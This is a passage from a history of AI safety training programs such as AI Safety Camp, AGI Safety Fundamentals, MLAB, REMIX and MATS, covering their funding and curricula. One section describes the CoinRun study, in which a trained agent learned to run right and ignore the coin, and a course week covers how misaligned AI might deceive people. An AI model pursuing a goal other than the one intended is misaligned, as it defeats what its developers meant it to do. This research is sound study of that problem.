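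The programs had similar numbers of places but differed widely in how much time participants spent in them. MIRI's 14 participants in 2016 spent about 32 weeks in total. CHAI's eight interns in 2020 would have spent roughly 100 to 130 weeks, and FHI's first nine scholars had contracts totalling more than 900 weeks. A retreat was also easier to fit around a job or a degree, although CFAR asked participants in 2019 not to come if they had a large deadline just afterwards.

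FHI took its first nine scholars from about 150 applicants (6%) and its next ten from about 250 (4%). It made slightly more offers than this, since a few people declined. The project manager recalled that the selection committee had never heard of just under half of the successful applicants before they applied, and had barely known another quarter. One member of the first cohort, who had worked for a related organisation since 2016, knew none of the other eight even moderately well. FHI's formal application process therefore reached people outside the circle that MIRI's early workshops had drawn on.

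The routes overlapped. In August 2018, the interns of MIRI and CHAI met for a weekend workshop. Joar Skalse, who wrote about agents' goals at MIRI's 2018 summer program, joined CHAI as a collaborator in 2021 while at Oxford. Someone could find out at a retreat whether the problems interested them and build a record of solving them at a university.

### Why were there so few places?

Some of these programs had hundreds of applicants, so a lack of interest wasn't the problem. At FHI, money wasn't the main constraint either. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists £1.3 million specifically for hiring future scholars, enough to pay the salaries of about 18 people for two years, before overheads. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and FHI never managed to spend a large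 part of it.

Sandberg blames the Faculty, which employed FHI's staff and had limited administrative capacity for hiring. In one case, FHI had to read and write 308 emails before it could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. FHI was planning to take about eight more scholars when the Faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds in 2020. The junior researchers gradually left, and the institute closed in 2024. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence and admits that his history is not unbiased. The Faculty might well describe its caution differently. Still, the unspent grant is hard to explain if FHI could hire freely.

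CHAI got around some of the same difficulties through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity founded in 2017 that hired people on behalf of university researchers. According to BERI's first grant proposal (BERI, 2017), no university staff could help when CHAI organised a workshop at short notice and outside working hours, so BERI found an event coordinator. A student, Smitha Milli, had been looking after CHAI's website until BERI lent the centre a web developer. BERI could try out a contractor on a short project with very little paperwork.

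A Berkeley administrator backed up BERI's account of the workshop, which matters because BERI was asking for money and had reason to make universities sound slow. Open Philanthropy also had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly, and it gave BERI $403,890 for the work. It later gave BERI another $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. Similarly, $210,000 in stipends went through BERI to summer fellows at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which became the first host of MATS.

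An outside charity could pay interns, but it couldn't supply experienced researchers to supervise them. CHAI had about 25 doctoral students in 2020, who also had their own theses to write. That summer's eight interns had eight mentors between them, and no mentor took more than two interns. Russell reported that mentoring helped the students' own research and taught them to manage people, but he planned only a modest expansion. In 2021, when mentoring was still remote, CHAI welcomed its largest group, 13 interns and three other collaborators (CHAI, 2021). A later list of CHAI's internship mentors has seven names.

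## How did volunteer camps and online courses let people enter from anywhere?

Before 2018, a newcomer who wanted to do AI safety research alongside other people usually had to win a place in Berkeley or Oxford. Over the next few years, volunteers and students set up two kinds of program that took up much less of established researchers' time. AI Safety Camp put newcomers into small teams to do research together. AGI Safety Fundamentals gave them a reading list and a weekly discussion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

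### Ten days in Gran Canaria

Linda Linsefors, who later took part in MIRI's 2018 summer program, had a doctorate in physics and had been studying AI safety online for about a year when she went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017. She wanted people to work with, so she asked around about renting a house and doing research together. Within a week, four other volunteers had joined her as organisers, and they met by video call.

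The organisers planned a small pilot on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, too many for the 12-person apartment the organisers had reserved, so they booked a whole hostel and held the full camp in April instead. They accepted 25 people, but four couldn't come. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of the 21 participants, excluding some expenses the organisers paid themselves. MIRI was one of four donors.

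Participants proposed the camp's topics, and five teams formed around the most popular ones. The camp had no teachers, and the organisers did not try to persuade anyone that AI safety mattered. Each team prepared online for about six weeks, so that nobody would have to spend the camp reading papers, and then worked together for ten days. According to Linsefors and the other organisers, some participants found the sessions for stuck teams surprisingly useful. But the sessions took up daylight hours that the teams wanted for research, so the organisers suggested making them optional and moving them to the evening.

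The organisers had hoped for a few hours of advice from senior researchers on each project, but even that was hard to get. Many researchers replied slowly, so their answers might come too late if the organisers waited until the teams had topics, but writing earlier would mean asking people who specialised in something else. The teams eventually had to approach advisers themselves.

Soon after the camp, one team had funding from Paul Christiano to continue its work on bounded rationality, the study of how an agent with limited computing power should reason, and another was writing a paper. Many participants were already junior researchers, so these results can't be credited entirely to the camp. Most of the organisers were exhausted and had no plans to lead another camp soon, but some participants took over and helped organise one in Prague that October. AI Safety Camp advertised much the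 same format for Prague, with seven weeks of online preparation, ten days in person and no fee.

### A coin in the wrong place

By 2021 the camp was a four-month online program. One of that year's six teams was Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. They began with a problem that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had described two years earlier, in which a program trained to reach red doors might learn to seek red things instead. Nobody had yet demonstrated this in a trained system, but Koch and Langosco had separately thought of trying. Lee Sharkey, from another team, suggested using Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically.

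In one of these games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. The team trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

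Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common, but this helps only if developers know in advance which two goals the program might confuse.

A program that misses the coin might also just be bad at the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared two explanations of a program's sequence of moves, τ. It could be an agent pursuing some goal, or a "device" that follows a fixed rule without one. Averaging over the possible goals gives the probability of those moves from an agent, and averaging over the possible rules gives their probability from a device. A program has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and, on average,

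p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

They tried this definition on a small grid. A program that reliably went to where its goal used to be had a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. A program that had memorised one route, and got lost when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to rely on watching what the program did.

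They also found that the program's two main parts, one that chooses moves and one that estimates how much reward to expect, had learned different things. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable to see whether the program would stop there, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

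The team presented the work at the camp's final online weekend, and a workshop soon accepted their paper. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after the first public version, proposed the formal definition and did much of the writing. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran the grid experiment. In 2022 the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, with thanks to the camp's organisers for bringing the authors together. Established researchers had given advice throughout, but they did most of their own work on the paper after the newcomers had a result. Few camp projects went this well. One 2021 team, which wanted to divide neural networks into modules, reported in AI Safety Camp's project summaries that it ran out of time before it could fit the pieces together.

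### Research leads

In 2018 AI Safety Camp's organisers had accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left applicants uncertain, and the organisers could not decide whether to choose people or topics first. By 2023 they had settled on choosing topics first. Someone with an idea and some research experience proposed a project as its "research lead", and everyone else applied to join a particular team. The lead set the direction, a team coordinator arranged meetings and checked on progress, and both also did research. The call for that year asked for at least ten hours a week over three and a half months. Participants could take part from any country and keep their jobs or continue their degrees, but they no longer spent ten days together in one building.

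Project leads did not need to be well known. AI Safety Camp (2023) describes fourteen projects. Pfau, from the CoinRun team, led one on whether language models explain their answers consistently, and Linsefors led another on how the brain produces human values. Koen Holtman, who sat on the European committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act, had seven participants draft text that the committee might use. This brought them closer to the committee than most newcomers could have got by themselves.

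Relying on one person to lead a team was risky. One project was about thinking with the help of language models, and its lead fell ill at the start and often had other commitments. The participants carried on with six smaller projects and had GPT-4 write most of their final summary.

The new format also needed few staff. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* describes a yearly cycle in which leads apply in September, improve their plans with the organisers' help in October, and choose their teams in December. The leads did most of the selection and supervision, so two people could run the 2024 camp for 159 participants. Even so, AI Safety Camp told donors that it would probably close without more money. The camp kept this format in 2026.

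### A reading list and a facilitator

Joining a research team is little help to someone who doesn't know what the field is about. In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a paper discussion group. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas. The usual advice for learning alone was to read the Alignment Forum, which mixed good ideas with half-finished ones, and to talk to researchers. Those conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask for them.

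That November, Dewi Erwan of Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a doctoral student who had worked on safety at DeepMind. Ngo offered to write a curriculum. In early 2021 they tried it on ten leaders of local AI safety groups. Ngo led five of them, and Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, led the other five. The ten were then meant to lead groups of their own.

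The second run, that summer, was open to anyone online. Erwan expected about 50 applications and received around 260, perhaps partly because many people were in lockdown. The organisers accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators. Each week, participants read for about two hours and then met by video for an hour and a half, in groups of about five with similar knowledge. After seven weeks, they could spend another four on a project. By early 2023, the course had eight weeks of discussions before the project.

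The format could grow because a facilitator doesn't have to be a researcher. The organisers judged that 11 of the 28 facilitators knew about as much machine learning as a computer science undergraduate, and that only four had a doctorate or professional experience in it. Facilitators who answered a survey had previously read about two-thirds of the core material and spent 2.6 hours a week on the course outside the discussions, which comes to less than six hours per participant over the seven weeks. People who had finished the course could lead a group the next time, so the number of facilitators could grow with the number of participants.

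Ngo saved more time by building the course from existing articles. An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to create an online AI safety course by writing its own material, and failed. In 2021 RAISE's founder was perplexed that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing material.

Some people in the field thought the course was unnecessary because anyone serious could read the sources alone. A person who can find a way through hundreds of unsorted posts may well make a good researcher, and in 2021 those who couldn't had few places to go after the course. But finding the right posts takes even very able people a lot of spare time. Other critics feared that teaching people about AGI would inspire some of them to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that a course could add little to the attention AGI received once ChatGPT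 had made it a regular subject in the news. They could give the second answer only in hindsight, since ChatGPT came out more than a year after the course began.

### What participants read

This was the curriculum for the run from January to March 2022.

| Week | Topic | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Machine learning | How neural networks learn, and how programs learn from rewards |
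| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | What the term means, and when there might be enough computing power to build it |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Why it is hard to reward the right behaviour, and why a system may learn a different goal anyway |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | How misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, including by deceiving people |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Training AI to imitate people, to earn their approval, or to infer what they want |
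| 5 | Decomposing tasks | Breaking up work that is too hard for people to judge as a whole |
| 6 | Other paradigms | Looking inside neural networks, and MIRI's mathematical research |
| 7 | AI governance | What policy and cooperation could contribute |
| 8 (some weeks later) | Projects | Participants present their own work |

The first three weeks were mostly about why AI might be dangerous, and the next three about technical remedies. Week 2 separated two problems that newcomers often confuse. "Outer alignment" fails when developers reward the wrong thing, while "inner alignment" fails when the system learns a different goal despite being rewarded for the right thing, as in CoinRun.

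Week 5 covered a problem with the week 4 methods, which all depend on a person recognising good work. Someone who hasn't read a long book can't tell whether an AI has summarised it well. But they can check the summary of a short passage, then a summary of several of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Another proposal has two AIs argue against each other while a person judges, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes.

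The course spent about half of week 6 on MIRI's research agenda, which MIRI's 2016 summer program had covered for two full days. Participants could get the curriculum changed. One participant, who had assumed before the course that any AGI would have goals, pointed out that the required readings for week 2 now took this for granted. Ngo agreed and replaced one of the readings with a report that argued the point.

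### What went wrong in 2021

About 71% of participants in the summer 2021 run attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. That is a high rate for a free online course, but only 83 people, about half, filled in the final survey, and they were probably the more enthusiastic ones. They rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 8.5 out of 10 and their facilitators at 8.4.

Participants rated the exercises 5.7. Facilitators rarely asked about them, so participants didn't do them. The projects got 6.6, mostly because people who hadn't completed one gave low scores. The organisers didn't explain the projects until about week six, and held a talk on planning research when the projects were nearly over. Participants wanted more time, someone to work with, and feedback on their ideas before they started. Many also finished the course still confused about inner and outer alignment,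 two of its most basic concepts.

Other problems arose because Erwan ran a program of nearly 200 people without a proper team. The website for arranging meeting times showed participants in India only one hour of the day instead of 24. Some groups gradually lost all their members, while others thrived. The application form asked open-ended questions, and the organisers thought they had probably rejected good candidates who wrote short answers. For the next run, they set up a team, rewrote the form and offered each facilitator £800, or £160 per participant in a group of five.

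### A paid summer of machine learning

A participant could finish AGI Safety Fundamentals without ever having trained a neural network. In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran ML Safety Scholars, an online program meant to teach undergraduates that skill as well as AI safety. Its manager was Thomas Woodside, who had written the software that sorted participants in the 2021 course into groups. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, three on deep learning (which uses large neural networks) and three on safety research, followed by an optional project. They wrote code, summarised papers and could get help from teaching assistants at almost any time of day. They worked 30 to 40 hours a week and received a stipend of $4,500, or $4,000 if they didn't do the project.

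More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many had assumed the stated hours were exaggerated. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two of them seemed to have enrolled only for the money. Women were much more likely than men to drop out, often because of family, health or other commitments. Woodside regretted not following up more with students who fell behind.

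Even so, Woodside concluded that the program had gone quite well and that the stipend was worth the cheating it attracted, because most graduates said they could not have taken part without the money. Every graduate answered the survey, which was required for the final payment. The survey did not include the 40% who dropped out, so it can't show how the program went for them.

Woodside recommended dropping the general machine-learning section, spending longer on deep learning, setting frequent deadlines, and giving students some late days to use as they liked. Students had fallen behind because assignments were due a week after the corresponding lessons, and some had copied in desperation. There were also too few teaching assistants to lead the small discussion groups, so students met in online rooms without one, and some found that nobody else had a camera or microphone on. Woodside decided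 never to hold discussions without a facilitator again. AGI Safety Fundamentals had much better results with similar technology, probably in part because facilitators led its discussions.

### From a student town to BlueDot Impact

By late 2022, the people who ran AGI Safety Fundamentals had left Effective Altruism Cambridge and founded BlueDot Impact. Their first course under the new name was scheduled for February to April 2023. BlueDot Impact said it had spent the previous months working with teaching experts and building better systems for participants to meet each other. It particularly wanted software engineers and students in technical subjects, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds.

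BlueDot Impact later divided the material into shorter courses. In early 2025 it still had 12-week courses in alignment and in governance, but it had added a five-day introduction that ran almost every week. By July 2026, it recommended starting with a 25-hour course on AGI strategy and listed separate courses on governance, technical safety and biosecurity. The technical safety course is free and takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, in groups of about eight, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022.

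The project is now a separate course, the Project Sprint, with its own application and weekly advice from an expert. This fixes the main complaint of 2021, that participants had too little help with their projects, but it also lets someone finish the technical course without attempting any research. A full-time employee can fit the whole course into a week's holiday, though with much less time to think between discussions than participants who took eight weeks.

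### Should everyone take the same course?

As BlueDot grew, people who wanted to start a course in their own city were often told to send newcomers to BlueDot instead. In 2025 an organiser from AI Safety Hungary, which runs its own online course, argued that this advice was harmful.

One reason was that BlueDot turned most applicants away. In March 2025 it accepted 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and anyone who missed a deadline might have to wait months for the next run. BlueDot's Adam Jones said that he, too, had met people he was excited about whom BlueDot had rejected, often because they were bad at written applications. Some got in on their third or fourth attempt.

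The organiser also thought that running a local group trains the people who run it, and that some go on to start larger projects. BlueDot grew out of a group in Cambridge. A local organiser may also know who is hiring in a city such as Brussels. Local courses can be very cheap. A volunteer project called AIS Collab had helped local groups teach about 400 people for the price of a Zoom account.

However, a central organisation can spread the work of running a course over many more people, and can usually run it more professionally. Professionalism matters most for experienced applicants, who may not take AI safety seriously if they first encounter it in a room of students. One researcher replied that AI safety, apart from governance, isn't a local problem, so organisers would do better to look for something nobody was doing than to copy BlueDot in another city. The researcher also doubted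 that the advice was as common as the organiser believed, because people often recommend BlueDot's reading list without meaning that everyone should take the course.

The organiser accepted that most newcomers should still go to BlueDot unless a good local group could take them. Erwan, by then at BlueDot, largely agreed with the criticism, pointed out that BlueDot had only six staff, and said that a serious rival would improve it. Nobody had good figures for which kind of course produced more researchers for the money. Ngo's curriculum was public, and the Cambridge organisers had been offering their guides to other groups since 2021, so a local course could use the same readings as BlueDot's and add what BlueDot's lacked, such as a place for someone BlueDot had rejected.

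## Why did new programs multiply in 2021 and 2022?

People who finished AGI Safety Fundamentals in the summer of 2021 had few further programs to apply to. By the end of 2022 they could also apply to a bootcamp, an online machine-learning course, a month of group research on neural networks, and two new mentored fellowships. Programs probably multiplied because philanthropists had more money to give, language models let newcomers run useful experiments, and new organisations needed engineers and could supply mentors.

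| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI releases the language model GPT-2 |
| 2021 | Redwood Research, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) start work |
| Late October 2021 | MATS begins a six-week trial |
| January 2022 | First run of Redwood's bootcamp, MLAB |
| Late February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens |
| Summer 2022 | First full MATS cohort; ML Safety Scholars; PIBBSS fellowship |
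| August 2022 | Second run of MLAB |
| November 7, 2022 | Second full MATS cohort begins training |
| November 11, 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| Winter 2022–23 | Redwood's interpretability program, REMIX |

The new organisations and Open Philanthropy's money fit the dates of the expansion better than FTX's money or the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy paid for the MATS trial and provided nearly all of Redwood's funding. FTX's money can't have started the expansion, because MATS and MLAB both began before the Future Fund opened. ChatGPT can't have started it either, because it came out on November 30, 2022, after every program in the table had taken applications.

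### Open Philanthropy's money, then FTX's

In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first MATS program and $10 million to Redwood, its first grant to that organization. Money alone wouldn't have produced new programs, since Open Philanthropy had been a large funder for years and FHI never managed to spend much of what it received in 2018. Redwood and MATS could use the money quickly because neither needed a university to hire people. Redwood was an independent nonprofit. MATS started at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), but its grants went through BERI, the charity that already handled grants for CHAI.

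According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX planned to distribute at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the first four months. AI received 76 of these grants, worth $20 million in total, which was about six times what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2015.

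The fund also made grants unusually fast. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to fund projects they thought promising, and paid them according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. Sixty of the 76 AI grants came through this process.

The fund gave some of this money directly to newcomers, through more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. It also provided up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, the clearest example of a program that depended on FTX.

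MATS never took any FTX money, its co-director Ryan Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. Older funders paid for its growth in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127 for the second cohort, five times as much as for the first. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, offered stipends to the third cohort. About 40% of the fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

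When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund shut down and its staff resigned. Redwood never received $6.6 million that the fund had awarded it. Many people who had received grants since August had to return them. AI Safety Camp had been relying on FTX money, and in early 2023 it asked Open Philanthropy to replace it. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, Open Philanthropy refused, and turned down at least one other field-building organisation in the same position. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* describes how the Hub used FTX money for outreach to AI researchers and for mentoring newcomers, then closed after about six months as its funding ran out.

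Organisers also lost funding they had expected but not yet received. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates the loss at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though this figure covers all work on the long-term future, not just AI.

The second full MATS cohort began its online training four days before FTX's bankruptcy. The cohort went ahead, with 58 fellows by MATS's count. The call for applications, *SERI MATS Program* (2022), had suggested that fellows might later apply to the Future Fund for grants as independent researchers, but they lost that option before they reached Berkeley.

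### Building neural networks from parts

Redwood's first big project was an attempt to train a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting injured. This required engineers who could train and modify neural networks. Redwood recruited almost entirely from the effective altruism movement, so it had good reason to teach some of these engineers itself. Buck Shlegeris, one of its leaders, had recruited programmers for MIRI through the AIRCS workshops.

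In November 2021, Redwood announced the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) together with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. Their announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021), offered three weeks of teaching by engineers from alignment organisations, from January 3 to 22. The organisers would pay for travel, housing and food, and supply a computer with the software already installed. They expected to invite about 20 people and accepted 28 from a much larger pool of applicants.

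Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. In the first week, participants learned PyTorch, a popular toolkit for machine learning, and used it to rebuild the basic parts of neural networks. In the second week, they built their own versions of GPT-2 and of BERT, a language model from Google. In the third week, they trained such models and learned to diagnose problems. Anyone who could stay a fourth week could do a project.

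Shlegeris thought people learned much faster from small, carefully chosen exercises than from reading papers or trying to reproduce whole studies, because they found out sooner whether they had understood. Participants spent most of the day programming in pairs. The organisers wanted strong programmers who had done about a year of university-level applied mathematics, but didn't require machine learning experience.

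In one early exercise, which did not involve language, participants wrote a raytracer, a program that draws a three-dimensional object. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford*, the announcement of a later two-week version, puts this exercise on the first day. A simple raytracer treats the object as a mesh of triangles and sends an imaginary ray from a camera through each pixel of the picture. It colours in each pixel whose ray hits a triangle.

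Suppose the camera is at point O, the ray points in direction D, and a triangle has corners A, B and C. Any point on the ray can be written as O + uD, where u says how far along it is. Any point in the plane of the triangle can be written as A + v(B − A) + w(C − A). To find where they meet, the program solves

O + uD = A + v(B − A) + w(C − A)

for the three numbers u, v and w. There is one equation for each dimension of space, which is enough to find all three unless the ray runs parallel to the triangle. The ray hits the triangle if u, v and w are all at least 0 and v + w is at most 1. For example, put the camera at (0, 0, 0), pointing along (1, 0, 0), and the corners at (2, −1, −1), (2, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 1). Then u = 2, v = 1/4 and w = 1/2, so it's a hit.

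The algebra is easy, but a 100-by-100-pixel picture of an object with 1,000 triangles requires ten million of these calculations, and doing them one at a time is very slow. With PyTorch, a programmer can arrange the numbers in large arrays and do many of the calculations together. Neural networks depend on the same technique, so participants practised it on a problem where they could see their mistakes on the screen.

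Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run of MLAB, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. Four offers is a large number, because about two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't start a job straight away. The need for engineers therefore explains much of why Redwood ran MLAB, but not all of it. Redwood's research team never had more than about 15 researchers, excluding interns, and Shlegeris also recommended the bootcamp to people who planned to do theoretical research or other work where it helps to understand machine learning.

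*Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022) announced Redwood Research's plan for a second run of about 40 participants, from August 15 to September 2. Participants in the first run had rated their likelihood of recommending future MLAB programs at 9.2 out of 10. Redwood lists no later runs, but *ARENA 2.0* explains that the organisers of ARENA, the London bootcamp, drew on MLAB's curriculum.

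### From exercises to research

MLAB participants rebuilt existing systems, but in October 2022 Redwood invited newcomers to investigate an open question about how GPT-2 produces particular kinds of behaviour. The work was in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau and colleagues, 2022) said that Redwood planned to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month, mostly in December and January, and pay them for their time.

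Redwood's researchers had recently finished a study of this kind. Given a sentence in which Bob and Alice go to a store and Alice gives an apple to someone, GPT-2 supplies the name Bob. The researchers traced this to a set of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information from one word to another. But when they removed the heads that seemed mainly responsible, GPT-2 could still do the task nearly as well, because other heads changed their behaviour and compensated. The researchers didn't know why the other heads did this. Someone with less experience might easily have stopped at the first set of heads and given a convincing but incomplete explanation.

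With dozens of inexperienced people working at once, Redwood needed a quick way to catch such mistakes, and it had just developed one called causal scrubbing. Suppose someone thinks that only certain heads affect GPT-2's choice of "Bob". A researcher can replace the activity in the rest of the network with activity from other sentences. If GPT-2 no longer chooses "Bob", the explanation has left out something important. Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation correct, but it gives reviewers a reason to take it seriously. Redwood planned to require the test for all serious results.

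REMIX is the best evidence that language models made new programs possible. GPT-2 was free to download and small enough for newcomers to run repeated experiments on, but it had been available since 2019, three years before REMIX. According to Nadeau and colleagues, Redwood had since gained a common standard of evidence, software that made complicated experiments quick to set up, and several worked examples. Newcomers could also run useful experiments without language models, as an AI Safety Camp team had shown with CoinRun in 2021.

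The first week of REMIX followed the format of MLAB. Participants started learning the software on Monday and by Friday were reproducing some of the results about Bob and Alice. They then investigated behaviours in small groups and criticised one another's findings. They didn't need experience in interpretability, and Redwood was keen to have people from any experimental science, including biology and economics. Redwood had helped MLAB participants get visas, but it couldn't promise visas for REMIX because it was paying participants to do research.

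Shlegeris had doubts about the research itself. He called it "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. When it looked at how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found what seemed to be a huge number of small effects and no simple mechanism. Shlegeris still expected the results to be worth the money, but said the decision to run REMIX also depended on what Redwood would gain by training people and practising large collaborations.

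Redwood Research ran the program that winter. In 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood wrote that many of the projects failed in predictable ways because participants had too little guidance from experienced researchers. They based this on conversations and gave no count of projects, so it's hard to say how common the problem was. But a newcomer could learn from the test only that an explanation was wrong. Deciding what to try next still took judgement, which a mentor could help with.

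### MATS begins with one mentor

MATS was built around mentors and began with one, Evan Hubinger. In autumn 2021 the SERI organisers asked facilitators of AGI Safety Fundamentals to recommend promising participants, then interviewed the people they recommended. Those who passed did a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each took an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it.

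Hubinger used these posts to decide who would go on to two months of original research on problems from a list he had written. The organisers also published the posts in December and asked readers for comments. They expected 10 to 15 posts. Kidd, who took part in the pilot, told Haimes that it had five participants.

When MATS started, its organisers had an experienced researcher who was willing to supervise and a course that had just produced people to choose from. Language models were not the reason it started, because the "theory" in ML Alignment Theory Scholars meant reasoning about alignment from first principles, which the organisers contrasted with running experiments.

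Kidd had recently finished a PhD in physics in Australia, where he also ran a local effective altruism group. He visited Berkeley during the pilot and gave the organisers so many suggestions that they asked him to help run the next round. Oliver Zhang, one of the founders, left to help start the Center for AI Safety, which ran ML Safety Scholars. Kidd and Christian Smith began running MATS together shortly afterwards and still do.

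The announcement of the next round, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, set out this sequence:

| Stage | Dates in 2022 | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | – | Learned as much about alignment as AGI Safety Fundamentals teaches |
| Application | By May 15, later May 22 | Answered questions set by each mentor they wanted to work with |
| Online training | June 6 to July 1 | Studied one research agenda for about ten hours a week |
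| Research sprint | July 4 to 15 | Tried working with a mentor |
| Research in Berkeley | July 25 to September 16 | Worked full-time on research |

Participants would receive housing, office space, $6,000 for completing the training and sprint, and $16,000 at the end. Mentors could recommend the most promising participants for further funding. On July 18, just after the sprint, participants published several posts. One was a clearer version of one of Hubinger's arguments, and two were about language models and similar systems, which even a program devoted to theory had begun to study.

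The organisers believed many people could do alignment research but lacked contacts, colleagues, savings or a willingness to take risks. A program could fix these problems with housing, an office and a stipend. It couldn't find more mentors as easily, and the organisers said mentors' time limited them. They would therefore rather turn away a strong applicant than accept a weak one, and they let mentors leave at any point. At first, they preferred participants to work on a mentor's agenda, where they might be useful as research assistants, rather than on their own ideas.

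MATS reports that its first full cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. Some mentors came from new organisations, including ARC and Aligned AI, and others from OpenAI and MIRI. Several had connections with earlier programs. Beth Barnes had been one of CHAI's first interns, and John Wentworth had written a post at MIRI's summer program in 2019. So by 2022, people who had entered the field only a few years earlier were already supervising others.

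CHAI had eight mentors for eight interns in 2020, while MATS had more than four fellows for each mentor. In its call for the next cohort, MATS promised fellows one to two hours a week with a mentor and help from its own technical staff. That cohort had 17 mentors, including Richard Ngo, who wrote the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and Nate Soares of MIRI.

Kidd had chosen the new mentors for the summer himself, mostly picking people whose writing had influenced him or who happened to work in the same Berkeley offices. Once MATS had funding for about 60 participants, this began to worry him, because the choice of mentors would affect which research directions the field pursued. Others worried about growth itself. Kidd recalls a memo arguing that an influx of people who didn't know the subject would dilute the community and spread bad ideas. He disagreed, but he made mentor selection much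 more systematic in later years.

### Steps in one path

The MATS organisers wanted to help people get from a reading group to a job in alignment research. They recruited the pilot entirely from AGI Safety Fundamentals, and from 2022 they asked all applicants for an equivalent understanding of the field. Mentors therefore didn't have to spend time on the basic arguments. The reading course referred people who wanted programming or machine-learning skills to other courses.

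MLAB's second run overlapped with ML Safety Scholars by a week, so Redwood let students from that course miss that week of MLAB and do both. In principle, someone could have started AGI Safety Fundamentals in January 2022, spent the summer in ML Safety Scholars, gone on to MLAB in August, begun training with MATS in November, and finished a research project in Berkeley by the end of February 2023. This route, which did not exist two years earlier, would have taken them from a first reading list to the end of a mentored fellowship in 14 months, with most of the costs paid.

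No single organisation planned the growth in programs. Woodside found that only 29% of ML Safety Scholars graduates had already taken AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar course. REMIX accepted people who weren't sure they wanted to work on AI safety. MATS encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet all its criteria, and said that several past participants hadn't expected to get in.

Participants also had no guarantee of a job at the end. The call for the winter cohort listed 13 organisations they might join, and at least six of these, including Anthropic, ARC, Redwood and Conjecture, had started since the beginning of 2021. But new organisations tend to be small, and they were all recruiting from much the same group of people. Kidd recalls that in the summer of 2022 everyone seemed to get funding and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, but "very few people got jobs". He later thought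 they had come about two years too soon.

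## How did entry programs become professional organisations after 2023?

When its winter 2022–23 fellows left Berkeley, MATS was still a project of a Stanford initiative, and a separate charity handled its grants. By late 2026 MATS was an independent charity with about 70 staff, and several smaller fellowships worked in much the same way.

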